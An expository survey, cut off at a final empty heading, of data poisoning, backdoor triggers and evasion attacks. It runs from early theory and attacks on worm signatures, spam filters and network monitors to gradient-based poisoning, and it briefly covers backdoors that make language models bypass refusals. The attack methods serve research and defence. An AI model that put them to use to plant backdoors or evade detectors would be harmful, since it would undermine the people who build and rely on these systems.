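# Data Poisoning, Backdoor Triggers and the Evasion Attacks They Enable

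## How poisoning, triggers and evasion differ and how they connect

In data poisoning, an attacker adds or alters some of the examples from which a machine learning system learns. This can make the trained model err more often. It can also plant a backdoor, so that the model behaves normally until an input contains a particular signal, called the trigger, and then gives an output the attacker chose. In an evasion attack, the attacker changes an input so that a trained model misjudges it, without interfering in the training. A spammer does this by rewording a message to get past a filter. Researchers study all of these attacks as part of adversarial machine learning. The attacks overlap because a backdoor has no effect until someone gives the model an input containing the trigger.

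Attackers can poison training data because of the way developers gather it. Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues (2020), in *Dataset Security for Machine Learning*, point out that computer security normally isolates a system from the outside world, whereas dataset builders harvest material from anonymous sources on the web. In an early example, Microsoft designed its chatbot Tay to learn language from its users, and it learned offensive statements. Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022), in *Wild Patterns Reloaded*, count this as a case of poisoning in practice.

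### Training, inference and the attacker's reach

Most of the research concerns supervised learning, which runs in two stages. During training a developer supplies examples, each an input $x$ with its label $y$ (an email, say, marked as spam or not), and an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters $w$, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so as to make a loss small. The loss scores how wrong the predictions are. For a training set $D$ of $n$ examples it is usually an average:

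$$L(D,w)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(y_i,x_i,w)$$

During inference, which the literature also calls testing or deployment, the parameters stay as they are and the model predicts labels for new inputs.

A classifier simple enough to work out by hand has both stages, training and inference. Its inputs are single numbers, normally distributed around −1 for class A and +1 for class B, with a standard deviation of 0.5 in each class. In training, the developer averages 100 examples of each class. At inference, the classifier assigns an input to the class whose average is nearer. With 100 examples per class, the averages will be very close to −1 and +1, so we can take the boundary between the classes to be 0. A B input is then misclassified only if it falls more than two standard deviations below its centre. The same holds in reverse for A, so the test error is 2.3%. A typical B input, at +1,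 must move by 1.0 before it is misclassified.

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes what an attacker may control at each stage. During training, the attacker may control part of the data, the labels, the model's parameters or the code of the learning algorithm. After deployment, the attacker may alter inputs, or may only be able to send queries and read the replies. Control over data does not always include control over labels. For example, anyone can submit a file to a threat-intelligence platform, but antivirus signatures or other outside methods determine whether it is labeled as malware. An attacker in that position needs clean-label poisoning, in which every poisoned example carries a label that looks correct to a human.

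An attacker's options also depend on how the victim obtains the model. Cinà and colleagues describe three arrangements: the victim trains from scratch on collected data, fine-tunes an existing model on it, or outsources the training entirely. Outsourcing gives a dishonest contractor complete control of training, but it rules out the cruder attack of making the model less accurate overall. A customer who checks the delivered model on a private validation set will reject one that errs too often, but a backdoored model can pass that check.

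Attackers also differ in what they know. A white-box attacker knows the data, the model and its parameters, which is rarely realistic but gives a worst case to test against. A black-box attacker may have to work on a surrogate model instead. In *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (2018), the attacker collects similar data, trains the surrogate, computes the attack against it, and then tries the attack on the real target.

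### Evasion with the model fixed

In an evasion attack $w$ is a given. The attacker starts from an input $x$ with true label $y$ and looks for a nearby input $x'$ on which the model does as badly as possible:

$$\max_{x'}\ \ell(y,x',w)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \|x'-x\|_p\le\varepsilon$$

The difference $x'-x$ is the adversarial perturbation, $\varepsilon$ is its maximum size, and the subscript $p$ determines how that size is measured. With $p=\infty$, the limit applies to the largest change in any one pixel, so the attacker can shift every pixel slightly. With $p=1$, it applies to the sum of the absolute changes, which favours large changes to a few pixels. Real inputs often have further constraints; for example, malicious code must still run after the attacker alters it.

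The usual method is projected gradient ascent. The attacker computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, which gives the direction in which a small change raises the loss fastest, and takes a step that way. The attacker then moves the result back inside the permitted region if it has left, and repeats the process. The runs in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* typically converged after about a hundred iterations. The small classifier requires no search because the best move for a B input is straight towards 0.

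### Poisoning as a problem on two levels

The poisoner's problem is harder, because the attacker never sets $w$ directly. The attacker chooses data and the victim then trains on it. Write $P$ for the poisoned examples, $D$ for the rest of the training set and $V$ for a set of clean examples on which the attacker judges the damage. Error-raising poisoning, in the form that Cinà and colleagues use for the whole family, is then

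$$\max_{P}\ L(V,w^{*})\quad\text{subject to}\quad w^{*}\in\arg\min_{w}\ L(D\cup P,\,w)$$

In the first part, the attacker chooses the mixture of clean and poisoned data so that the trained parameters do worst on clean inputs. In the second, the victim trains as usual, picking the parameters with the lowest loss on that mixture. The attacker and victim have opposing goals on data from the same distribution, and each change to $P$ requires a new training run, at least in principle.

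There is a way round the retraining when the model is simple enough. At the end of training the gradient of the training loss with respect to $w$ is zero. If the attacker nudges one poisoned example $x_p$, the gradient has to return to zero, and this condition determines how far $w^{*}$ moves. Writing $L_{\mathrm{tr}}$ for the training loss and $L_V$ for the loss on $V$, the chain rule gives

$$\nabla_{x_p}L_V=-\left(\nabla_{x_p}\nabla_w L_{\mathrm{tr}}\right)\left(\nabla_w^{2}L_{\mathrm{tr}}\right)^{-1}\nabla_w L_V$$

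and the attacker can climb this gradient just as an evader climbs the other one. The catch is the matrix in the middle, which has a row and a column for every parameter. A network with a million parameters, modest by present standards, would need a trillion entries. So the formula suits support vector machines and logistic regression, while attacks on deep networks rely on approximations. In the small classifier the lower level is just an average, and a sum on paper shows where any set of poisoned examples would put the boundary.

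### Why a backdoor needs both stages

A backdoor attacker wants the model to stay accurate and also to respond to a trigger $t$. Both wishes go into the upper level. Let $V_t$ be a set of inputs with the trigger added, each paired with the output that the attacker wants:

$$\min_{P}\ L(V,w^{*})+L(V_t,w^{*})\quad\text{subject to}\quad w^{*}\in\arg\min_{w}\ L(D\cup P,\,w)$$

The lower level is the same as before. In the upper level, the first term keeps the model accurate on clean inputs to avoid suspicion, and the second rewards the planted response. Many attacks don't solve this problem. Instead, the attacker picks a pattern, adds it to a random subset of the training images and changes their labels to the chosen class, and the model learns to link the pattern to that class through ordinary training. Cinà and colleagues sort the patterns into patches that replace a few neighbouring pixels,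 functional triggers that spread faintly over the whole image or vary with it, and semantic triggers such as sunglasses on a face.

Removing the trigger from $V_t$ leaves targeted poisoning, which makes a model give wrong outputs for a few specific clean inputs. The attacker needs no access after training but must choose those inputs in advance. A trigger lets the attacker choose them later but requires a second point of access. Poisoned data first links the pattern to an output, and then the pattern has to reach the deployed model, normally in the same form as in training. For a face-recognition system, wearing the right glasses in front of the camera may be enough. A pattern that appears often in normal use would be a poor choice because it would cause errors that users notice.

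Vassilev and colleagues call backdoor attacks the only ones in the literature that require control of both training and test data. An attacker can still add poison to an ordinary evasion attack, which doesn't require it, and such joint attacks have their own literature. In the small classifier, poison that moved the boundary towards +1 would also shorten the distance a B input has to move. Combining attacks does not always help the attacker. Wang and Luan (2026), in *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era*, cite work in which poisoning made it easier to tell whether a given record was in the training data, but also work in which a backdoor made a model harder to copy through queries.

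A trigger can lie partly outside the input. *Trusted Weights, Treacherous Optimizations?* (2026) describes an attack in which the model gives the planted response only when the input contains a certain token and the software running the model applies a certain optimisation. Someone who tested the same weights on the same inputs without that optimisation would see nothing wrong.

### How a trigger differs from an adversarial perturbation

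A triggered image and an adversarially perturbed one can look alike, since both are ordinary pictures with something added, but their effects come from different sources. An evader computes a perturbation for one input against a model that somebody else has trained, and the evasion formula does not ensure that the perturbation works on other inputs. A backdoor attacker chooses the pattern first and relies on training to make it effective on many inputs. The pattern therefore need not be small or carefully computed.

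A pattern can work on many inputs without being a trigger, however. Vassilev and colleagues describe universal perturbations, single small patterns that cause errors on most images and even transfer between network architectures, without any poisoning. Conversely, some functional triggers change with the image, so what stays the same is the rule for making the patterns. The dependable test is what would happen if the developer retrained the model on clean data. The planted response to a trigger would be gone, but an evader could still search for perturbations that fool the new model.

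### Measures

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that a model gets right. The small classifier has a clean accuracy of 97.7%. Error-raising poisoning is meant to lower this figure, and defenders tend to discover the poisoning through that drop. A successful backdoor leaves the figure almost unchanged, so a good test score is not evidence that a model has no backdoor.

The main measure of a backdoor is the attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs on which the model gives the attacker's output. The test inputs should come from classes other than the attacker's target class, because a model without a backdoor would usually give the target label to inputs from that class anyway. Researchers should also report clean accuracy, the model's accuracy on inputs without the trigger, because a model that gave the attacker's output for every input would have a 100% success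 rate but would be easy to notice.

Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that a model still classifies correctly when they carry adversarial perturbations of up to a stated size, and it can't be interpreted without that size. If every input to the small classifier may move by up to 0.5, the classifier is right only on inputs that began more than 0.5 from the boundary on the correct side, and its robust accuracy is 84%. If inputs may move by up to 1.0, it is 50%. These values are exact because the best attack on this classifier is obvious. For a neural network, experimenters run the strongest attack they have and count the inputs that the model still classifies correctly, which gives an upper limit on robust accuracy that a better attack may lower.

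The poison rate is the share of the training set that the attacker has added or altered. Ten poisoned examples next to 200 clean ones make a rate of 10/210, or 4.8%. Cinà and colleagues class rates up to 10% as small and up to 30% as medium. For the enormous text collections used to train language models, the absolute number of poisoned documents is a better guide to the attacker's effort than the rate, because even 0.1% of a billion documents is a million documents.

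### Adversarial training

The standard defence against evasion is adversarial training, in which the developer perturbs the training inputs to maximise the loss, keeps their correct labels, and trains on the result:

$$\min_{w}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \max_{\|x_i'-x_i\|_p\le\varepsilon}\ \ell(y_i,x_i',w)$$

This is also a two-level problem, but the roles are reversed from poisoning, where the attacker chooses first and the developer responds by training. Here the developer chooses $w$ in anticipation of the attacker, who solves the inner problem in response to the current model. The formula also assumes that the pairs $(x_i,y_i)$ are trustworthy, so it offers no assurance if an attacker has supplied some of them.

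Vassilev and colleagues list adversarial training among the few defences that have remained effective against strong attacks, though it usually lowers clean accuracy somewhat and takes a great deal of computing, since the developer has to generate new perturbations throughout training. It would not help the small classifier, which has only one number per input and therefore no more robust feature to use. It would move both class means towards 0 by the same amount, leaving the boundary where it was.

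### The terms in NIST's taxonomy

NIST groups attacks on predictive models by the harm they cause. An availability breakdown deprives users of a reliable service, as when a poisoned spam filter blocks too much legitimate mail. An integrity violation makes the model produce the predictions the attacker wants. A privacy compromise extracts information about the model or its data.

| Attack | NIST's name and number | What the attacker must control | Harm |
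|---|---|---|---|
| Error-raising poisoning | Availability poisoning, NISTAML.013 | Training data | Availability |
| Targeted poisoning | Targeted poisoning, NISTAML.024 | Training data | Integrity |
| Backdoor | Backdoor poisoning, NISTAML.021 and .023 | Training data and later inputs | Integrity |
| Evasion | Evasion, NISTAML.022 | Later inputs | Integrity |

Clean-label poisoning has its own number, NISTAML.012, although the term describes a restriction on the attacker, who can use the method to cause either kind of harm. All these numbers come from the section headings in Vassilev and colleagues. In June 2025, NIST reported an error on one page of the index at the front.

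Other writers use different names for these attacks. "Indiscriminate" poisoning is poisoning that raises a model's error, and "trojan" usually means a backdoor or its trigger. *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* also uses two older terms, "causative" for attacks that can manipulate both training and test data and "exploratory" for attacks that can manipulate only test data.

NIST classifies attacks on generative systems, such as chatbots, separately. The categories for data poisoning and backdoors are much the same as before, but attacks at inference are divided into direct prompting and prompt injection. NIST also adds a fourth harm, misuse, which covers attacks that get around the developer's restrictions on the model. Backdoors can enable misuse too. Vassilev and colleagues mention poisoning that makes a word or phrase unlock outputs the model would otherwise refuse, whenever it appears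 in a prompt.

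## 1993 to 2010: malicious examples, spam filters and network monitors

Theorists worked out how much malicious data a learning algorithm can tolerate before anyone used such data to attack a working system. In 1985 the computer scientist Leslie Valiant extended his model of learning from examples to let an adversary corrupt some of them, and suspected that learning would then succeed only if the error rate was very low. In *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors* (1993), Kearns and Li proved a limit on this rate that applies to every learning algorithm, however much data and computing it uses.

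### How much malicious data a learner can tolerate

In their model the learner asks for examples of two classes, one example at a time. With probability $\beta$ the adversary supplies the example, and it can be anything at all. The adversary knows the correct rule, the distribution of the genuine examples and the internal state of the learner. The learner has to reach an error below $\varepsilon$ on each class, whatever that distribution happens to be. Kearns and Li proved that this is impossible, for all but trivial sets of possible rules, unless

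$$\beta<\frac{\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon}$$

For an error of 5%, the malicious share must therefore stay below 4.8%.

The proof constructs two situations that give the learner identical data. Suppose a filter is learning which mail a user wants. Anna wants invoices but not newsletters, Ben wants the reverse, and they agree about all other mail. Invoices make up 5% of the mail Anna wants, and newsletters make up 5% of the mail she doesn't. For Ben, the two are swapped. While the filter learns from Anna, the adversary adds newsletters to the examples of wanted mail and invoices to the examples of unwanted mail. If 4.76% of the examples in each class are malicious, genuine invoices make up 95.24% of 5%, or 4.76%, of her wanted examples, the same share as the planted newsletters. The adversary does the opposite to Ben's mail and produces the same mixture. However the filter classifies invoices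 and newsletters, it will be wrong about 5% of the wanted or unwanted mail for at least one of the two users. More examples would not help, because they would come from the same mixture.

Learning is possible just below the limit, but it takes many examples. If the malicious share is $\Delta$ below the limit, the learner needs at least on the order of $\varepsilon/\Delta^2$ examples, according to *Noise-tolerant Learning Near the Information-theoretic Bound*. Halving the gap therefore quadruples this minimum.

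Random errors do much less harm. Kearns and Li contrast their result with earlier work in which efficient algorithms learned some kinds of rule even with nearly half of the labels flipped at random. An adversary does more harm because it can choose the examples. But the bound assumes the worst distribution as well as the worst adversary, and real mail may not contain two categories as evenly matched as Anna's and Ben's, so the bound can't predict how much damage a given amount of poison will do to a given filter.

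Kearns and Li also found that learners which see examples of only one class tolerate a far smaller share of malicious examples. If the rule to be learned requires every feature on a list to be present, and the list is drawn from $n$ possible features, the tolerable share is below $\varepsilon/(n-1)$, where $\varepsilon$ is the target error. With 101 features and a target error of 5%, the share is below 0.05%. Theorists still use the malicious noise model, and *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (2025) compares it with a variant.

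### Worms that mislead the signature learner

A worm is a program that spreads by breaking into one computer after another, often through the same flaw. In their 2006 paper *Paragraph*, Newsome, Karp and Song attacked Polygraph, a research system that learned to recognise worm traffic. A polymorphic worm scrambles most of its content in each copy, but a few byte strings have to stay the same or the break-in fails. One of Polygraph's learners looked for every string common to all its worm samples, and its signature matched any message containing all of those strings.

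The attacker controlled only the content of the worm's messages, and every sample in the training pool was a real worm with a correct label. The attack added "red herrings", strings the break-in did not need. In one version, every copy at first carried all of them, so the signature required them all. When the attacker left one out, the signature missed every copy until the learner caught a new sample and updated. The attacker then left out another.

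A second version did not require the attacker to watch for updates. Each copy carried each of $\alpha$ red herrings with probability $p$. After $s$ samples, about $\alpha p^{s}$ of them had appeared in every sample by chance and entered the signature, which would then miss a new copy with probability

$$F(s)=1-p^{\,\alpha p^{s}}$$

With 400 red herrings and $p=0.995$, the formula gives a miss rate of 70% after 100 samples and 15% after 500. Newsome and colleagues built this version around a real exploit for a web server, and the rates they measured matched the formula.

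They then simulated an outbreak among a million vulnerable machines, with a learner that monitored 1,000 addresses and distributed each new signature instantly. An ordinary polymorphic worm infected 4,990 machines, about 0.5%, before the learner had the five samples it needed. Dropping the red herrings one by one raised this to 330,000, and the random version infected 305,000. Instant distribution favours the defender, so a real outbreak might have been worse, but nobody had yet deployed such a system widely.

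Kearns and Li's bound does not cover this attack, because none of the samples was an error. In their model, the examples that test the finished rule come from the same distribution as the genuine training examples. The worm's author changed that distribution once the signature was out, which makes the attack an early combination of poisoning and evasion. (Later attackers of malware detectors did the reverse, and planted a feature whose presence lets a malicious file through.)

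Other learners resisted the red herrings better. A rival system called Hamsa stopped adding strings to a signature once the signature caused few enough false alarms on innocent traffic, and with the same settings it missed only 5% of worms after 100 samples. Polygraph also had a Bayesian learner, which added up evidence from many strings and set its alarm threshold using innocent traffic alone. Red herrings had no useful effect on it. But Newsome and colleagues found that if each worm copy carried some of a group of strings that occur together in one kind of legitimate request, those requests could look more suspicious than the worm. The learner then had to block those requests or let every worm through, and collecting more samples did not help.

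In *Limits of Learning-Based Signature Generation with Adversaries* (2008), Venkataraman, Blum and Song later derived general lower bounds for learning signatures under such attacks. Newsome and colleagues thought it more promising to run the vulnerable software, watch the worm compromise it and keep only the features that mattered to the break-in. This required installing the software at each monitoring point, whereas a pattern learner could work from the traffic at a network gateway.

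### Poisoning a spam filter

In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (2008), Nelson, Barreno and colleagues studied attacks on SpamBayes, a spam filter that people had downloaded more than 700,000 times. The attackers could send mail that the victim would later use to retrain the filter, but they could choose only the body of a message, not its headers, and the victim always correctly labelled their messages as spam. They aimed to make the filter reject legitimate mail until the user either lost an important message or stopped using the filter.

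SpamBayes gives each word a score from 0 to 1, according to how often it appears in spam and in legitimate mail. If a word $w$ appears in a share $s_w$ of the spam messages used for training and in a share $h_w$ of the legitimate ones, its raw score is

$$P(w)=\frac{s_w}{s_w+h_w}$$

The filter smooths these scores, combines the most informative ones in a message, and labels the message spam, legitimate or unsure. A word that appears in 50 of 5,000 legitimate messages and in none of 5,000 spam messages has a raw score of 0. After the filter trains on 101 attack messages that contain the word, the score rises to 0.66, and the word counts as evidence of spam.

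Each word's score is independent of the others, so an attacker who knows nothing about the victim's mail does best to include as many words as possible. Nelson and colleagues called this a dictionary attack. They tried it with an English dictionary of 98,568 words and with the 90,000 most frequent words in a collection of Usenet posts, which included slang and common misspellings. When 101 attack messages were added to 10,000 others, a poison rate of 1%, the Usenet version made the filter misclassify 36% of legitimate mail.

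That rate makes the attack look somewhat more impressive than it was, because the messages were very long. At 2%, the Usenet attack contained 6.4 times as many words as all the original mail. A defender who counted words would have noticed it at once.

A more discreet attacker could target one future message, such as a competitor's bid for a contract, by sending spam containing words the bid was likely to use. Nelson and colleagues tested this on 20 target messages with a training set of 5,000. With 300 attack messages, guessing 30% of each target's words changed the classification of 60% of the targets.

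They also tried two defences. One, Reject On Negative Impact (RONI), was an early form of sanitisation. It trained a small filter with and without each candidate message and discarded the message if including it made the filter perform too much worse on a validation set of 50 messages. Adding a dictionary attack message reduced the number of legitimate messages classified correctly by at least 6.8 on average, compared with at most 4.4 for an ordinary spam message, so a simple cut-off caught every dictionary attack message without a false alarm. The trial was small, with 120 ordinary spam messages for comparison. RONI could not identify the focused attack, which targets a future message, so the damage may not show up in the validation set.

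The second defence reset the filter's thresholds after each retraining. The filter no longer classified legitimate mail as spam, but it marked almost all spam as "unsure", even at a poison rate of 1%. RONI appealed more to the filter's users. When someone on the SpamBayes mailing list suggested implementing it, Van Gasse (2008) replied in *interesting paper* that he probably already did something similar by intuition when he trained his filter by hand.

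### The distinctions that Barreno and colleagues drew

To describe their attacks, Nelson and colleagues used a classification that Barreno and four co-authors had published in 2006 in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* It asks three things about an attack:

- **Influence:** an attack is causative if it reaches the training data and exploratory if it does not.
- **Security violation:** an integrity attack gets something harmful past the model, and an availability attack makes it reject what it should accept.
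- **Specificity:** a targeted attack concerns a particular kind of input, and an indiscriminate one a broad class of them.

The dictionary attack is causative, indiscriminate and aimed at availability. The attack on the competitor's bid is the same except that it is targeted. Padding a spam message with innocent words to get it past a trained filter is an exploratory integrity attack. The worm's red herrings are a causative integrity attack, but that label doesn't cover the attacker later removing them. The classification has no separate category for poisoning meant only to make a later evasion succeed, and the next attack was of this kind.

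### ANTIDOTE: tilting a network monitor

In *ANTIDOTE*, Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2009) considered an attacker who wants to send a denial-of-service flood of traffic across an internet provider's network without setting off its alarm. The attacker prepares by sending extra traffic, called chaff, while the alarm system learns what normal traffic looks like.

The alarm system relied on principal component analysis (PCA). At each moment the traffic on $N$ links forms a vector $y$, a point in $N$-dimensional space. Traffic on different links tends to rise and fall together, so the points lie close to a flat surface with far fewer dimensions. PCA finds this surface by picking the directions in which the training data vary most. In Abilene, a research network in the United States, four directions captured most of the variation. If the columns of $V$ are these directions and $\mu$ is the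 average traffic, the detector raises an alarm when the part of the traffic that lies off the surface is too large:

$$\left\|(I-VV^{\top})(y-\mu)\right\|^{2}>Q$$

A flood of size $\delta$ along one route adds $\delta a$ to the traffic, where $a$ has a 1 for each link on the route and a 0 for every other link. If $a$ makes an angle $\varphi$ with the normal surface, the flood's visible deviation, which is the part perpendicular to the surface, has length $\delta\|a\|\sin\varphi$. Chaff sent along the same route during training increases the variance in the direction $a$. PCA fits the surface to the directions of greatest variance, so the surface tilts towards $a$ and $\varphi$ shrinks. If $\varphi$ fell from 60° to 20°, the attacker could send about two and a half times as much traffic for the same visible deviation.

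Writing $Y$ for the ordinary training traffic, $C$ for the chaff and $B$ for the most chaff the attacker can afford, Rubinstein and colleagues put the attacker's problem in this form:

$$\max_{C\ge 0,\ \delta}\ \delta\quad\text{subject to}\quad (V,\mu,Q)=\mathrm{PCA}(Y+C),\quad \left\|(I-VV^{\top})(y+\delta a-\mu)\right\|^{2}\le Q,\quad \|C\|_{1}\le B$$

Like the other poisoning problems, it has two levels, but here the attacker judges the poison only by how large a flood it will later hide.

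Solving this problem properly would require seeing the whole network and its future traffic, which no real attacker can do. Rubinstein and colleagues included an attacker with this knowledge to find the limits of the method. Their more realistic attacker controls one entry point and sees only the current traffic there. This attacker adds chaff when traffic is already above average, and adds more the higher the traffic is. This increases the variance more than adding chaff at random times.

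Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2008), in *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA*, had measured the effect on data from Abilene, a network of 12 sites, with a reading every five minutes. The detector missed 4% of attacks when trained on clean data. After a week of chaff that raised traffic on the affected links by an average of 4%, the miss rate doubled. With a 10% rise, it reached 24%. Keeping more principal components did not protect the detector.

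An attacker could do even better by adding chaff gradually. The provider retrained the detector every week, after removing whatever the previous week's model had flagged as anomalous. In the attack the researchers called Boiling Frog, the attacker started with a little chaff and increased the amount each week. Each new model had been trained on some chaff, so it was more likely to accept the slightly larger amount that followed. When traffic grew by 5% a week, the attacker had a 50% chance of evading detection after three weeks.

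The defence, also called ANTIDOTE, replaced variance with the median absolute deviation, which a few extreme values cannot change much. This is the median distance of the data from their median. For the numbers 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 it is 1, and it stays at 1 if the 5 becomes 500, whereas the variance jumps from 2 to about 39,600. ANTIDOTE used an existing algorithm, PCA-GRID, to find the directions in which this measure is greatest. Because the actual deviations had longer tails than a normal distribution, it also set a new alarm threshold using the Laplace distribution, which allows for more large deviations.

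On clean data, ANTIDOTE's misses and false alarms were not significantly different from those of ordinary PCA. Under poisoning, moderate amounts of chaff brought ordinary PCA close to random guessing, while ANTIDOTE limited the rise in missed attacks, rejected more of the contaminated data and protected nearly all routes through the network. But the attacks were designed to inflate variance, which ANTIDOTE had replaced with a median-based measure. Chaff designed against that measure would have been a harder test.

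### How fast an attacker can move a detector

Work on the Boiling Frog attack had not established how far an attacker could push a detector that keeps retraining. *Online Anomaly Detection under Adversarial Impact* (Kloft and Laskov, 2010) answered this for a simpler detector, which averages its $n$ training points and flags anything farther than a radius $r$ from that centre. The attacker's best strategy is to keep inserting points just inside the boundary, on the side facing the attack they eventually want to hide. The detector accepts each point as normal, and its centre moves slightly towards the attack.

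The speed depends on how much old data the detector keeps. If it keeps everything, each new point has less effect than the last, and after $i$ attack points the centre has moved at most $\ln(1+i/n)$ radii. Moving it 5 radii would take about 147 times as many points as the original training set. A detector that has to follow changing traffic must discard old data. With a fixed window of $n$ points, the centre moves $i/n$ radii, so moving it 5 radii takes only 5 times as many points as the window holds. Discarding the old point nearest to each new one slowed the attacker in simulations with few dimensions but made little difference in those with many.

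These figures assume that nothing but attack points arrives. If the attacker supplies only a share $\nu$ of the incoming data, the legitimate points pull the centre back, and they pull harder the farther it has moved. The two effects balance when $\nu=(1-\nu)D$, where $D$ is the displacement in radii, so on average the centre can never move farther than

$$D=\frac{\nu}{1-\nu}$$

Turned round, this means that the attacker needs a share of $D/(1+D)$, which has the same form as Kearns and Li's limit.

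Kloft and Laskov tested the prediction on web requests to a German research institute, using 20 kinds of attack. For one exploit they calculated a critical share of 15.2%, and in simulation the poisoning succeeded at 16% and failed at 14%. Across all 20, the attacker needed between about 5% and 15% of the traffic, which is a lot on a busy site. But the ceiling depends on legitimate traffic staying centred where it began, and detectors are retrained because traffic drifts.

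### What researchers believed by 2010

By 2010 these researchers regarded training data as a point of attack in its own right, and the worm and spam studies had shown that correct labels did not make the data safe. The researchers were fairly hopeful about defences. Rubinstein and colleagues concluded that robust statistics could strengthen useful methods not designed to withstand attack, and Kloft and Laskov concluded that an attacker who controlled too small a share of the traffic could not succeed. Nelson and colleagues were less sure about defending against attacks on a single future message, which they left as an open problem.

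All this evidence came from simple models, and researchers had worked out each attack by hand from the way the particular system learned. *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (2012) instead used gradients to compute the poison. The paper described earlier work on poisoning as confined to simple anomaly detectors, which overlooks the attacks on Polygraph and SpamBayes.

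## 2012 to 2026: poisoning that raises test error

When a model is just a pair of averages, an attacker can calculate the effect of poison by hand. Suppose someone adds ten examples at +9, all labelled A, to the small classifier's 100 genuine examples of each class, for a poison rate of 4.8%. The average of class A moves from −1 to −0.09, and the boundary, halfway between the two averages, moves from 0 to 0.45. The classifier now misclassifies 13.8% of B inputs and 0.2% of A inputs, so its test error rises from 2.3% to 7.0%. A single example at +91 would do the same damage, because nothing limits how far one example can move an average.

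Most models respond to a new example in a less obvious way, and the attacker needs a method for finding the harmful ones.

### Gradients through a support vector machine

A support vector machine separates two classes with a boundary that leaves the widest possible margin on either side. Only the examples at the edge of the margin or beyond it, called support vectors, affect where the boundary goes. With labels of +1 and −1, the machine classifies an input $x$ by the sign of

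$$f(x)=\sum_j \alpha_j y_j K(x_j,x)+b$$

Here $\alpha_j$ is the weight of training example $j$ (zero unless the example is a support vector), $b$ is an offset, and $K$ measures how similar two inputs are.

In *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, Biggio, Nelson and Laskov looked for the single example $x_c$, with a fixed label, that would do the most harm. They measured harm by the hinge loss on clean validation examples. This loss is zero for an input that lies well on the correct side of the boundary, and grows steadily as the input falls short of that:

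$$\max_{x_c}\ \sum_k \max\bigl(0,\ 1-y_k f_{x_c}(x_k)\bigr)$$

To follow the gradient of this sum, the attacker has to know how the weights and the offset respond when $x_c$ moves slightly. After training, every support vector at the edge of the margin satisfies $y_i f(x_i)=1$, and the sum of all the $y_j\alpha_j$ is zero. If the move is small enough that no example changes its role, the same equations must hold afterwards, so the changes in the offset and the weights, $\mathrm{d}b$ and $\mathrm{d}\alpha_s$, have to satisfy

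$$Q_{ss}\,\mathrm{d}\alpha_s+y_s\,\mathrm{d}b=-\alpha_c\,\mathrm{d}Q_{sc},\qquad y_s^{\top}\,\mathrm{d}\alpha_s=0$$

The subscript $s$ stands for the support vectors at the edge of the margin and $c$ for the attack example, and $Q_{ij} = y_iy_jK(x_i,x_j)$. The system has one equation for each of those support vectors plus one more, so the attacker can solve it quickly when the training set is small.

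The attacker copies an example from the target class, flips its label, and adds it to the training data. After training the model, the attacker moves the example a short step along the gradient of the validation loss, updates the model, and repeats until the loss stops rising. The search finds a good position but not necessarily the best one. On artificial data with a linear boundary, the loss kept rising as the example moved away from the other data, so the researchers had to confine the example to a box.

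They then tried the attack on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, training machines on 100 images to tell 7 from 1, 9 from 8 and 4 from 0. In the runs they presented, one poisoned image raised the error from 2–5% to 15–20%. Flipping the label of a random image did much less harm. The attack had made the poisoned images look more like the digits on their labels. A 7 labelled as a 1 had become straighter at the bottom, and a 9 labelled as an 8 had become rounder.

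These runs made the attack look more effective than it usually is. *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (2014) reports a larger experiment, with several poisoned images and many random training sets, in which the attacker had to poison at least 4% to 6% of the training data to reach an error of 15% to 20%. The attacker also knew the victim's whole training set.

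### Influence functions and back-gradients

For other models, the attacker has to deal with a matrix that has a row and a column for every parameter. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, found a way to use this matrix without writing it down. An influence function, a tool from robust statistics, estimates how a trained model would change if one training example counted slightly more. The effect of giving example $z$ more weight on the loss at a test example $z'$ is

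$$I(z,z')=-\nabla_w \ell(z',w)^{\top}H^{-1}\,\nabla_w \ell(z,w)$$

where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. Instead of inverting $H$, Koh and Liang looked for the vector $v$ that satisfies $Hv=\nabla_w\ell(z',w)$. Standard methods can find it by multiplying trial vectors by $H$, and for one training example each multiplication costs about as much as computing a gradient. The same $v$ then serves for every training example. To check the estimates, they took the 500 examples with the most influence on one misclassified digit, removed each in turn and retrained a logistic regression model. The predicted and actual changes matched closely.

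Influence functions can also predict how altering a training image's pixels will affect the trained model. Koh and Liang used this to make training images that looked unaltered but reversed a network's predictions on chosen test images. This was targeted poisoning, and they trained only the network's last layer on the poisoned images.

Muñoz-González, Paudice and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization*, wanted to poison every layer. The earlier gradient attacks assumed that training had reached a minimum to good accuracy, whereas neural network training often stops before that. Their method differentiates through the training steps themselves. If training consists of $T$ steps of size $\eta$, the attacker begins at the end, with $d=0$ and $u$ equal to the gradient of the validation loss with respect to the final parameters. For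 each step, going backwards, the attacker updates

$$d\leftarrow d-\eta\,(\nabla_{x_p}\nabla_w L_{\mathrm{tr}})\,u,\qquad u\leftarrow u-\eta\,(\nabla_w^{2}L_{\mathrm{tr}})\,u$$

At the end, $d$ is the direction in which to move the poisoned example $x_p$. Storing the parameters from every step would take too much memory, so the method reconstructs them by undoing the steps one at a time. A training run of 200 steps or fewer gave usable gradients.

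The researchers tested the method on classifiers for spam and ransomware, each trained on only 100 clean examples. When the attacker controlled 15% of the data, error on spam rose to as much as 30% for two linear classifiers and to 25% for a neural network with ten hidden neurons. On ransomware, the network was about as vulnerable as the linear models. Poison computed for one linear model worked nearly as well on the other and did some harm to the network, but poison computed for the network did much less harm to the linear models.

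Another attack targeted a logistic regression model that recognised all ten digits. About 60 poisoned images among 1,000 clean ones nearly doubled its error. A narrower attack on the 8s was more effective. It used 40 poisoned images to raise the error on that digit from about 20% to 50%, mostly by making the model read 8s as 3s, and barely affected the other digits.

### What a filter can guarantee

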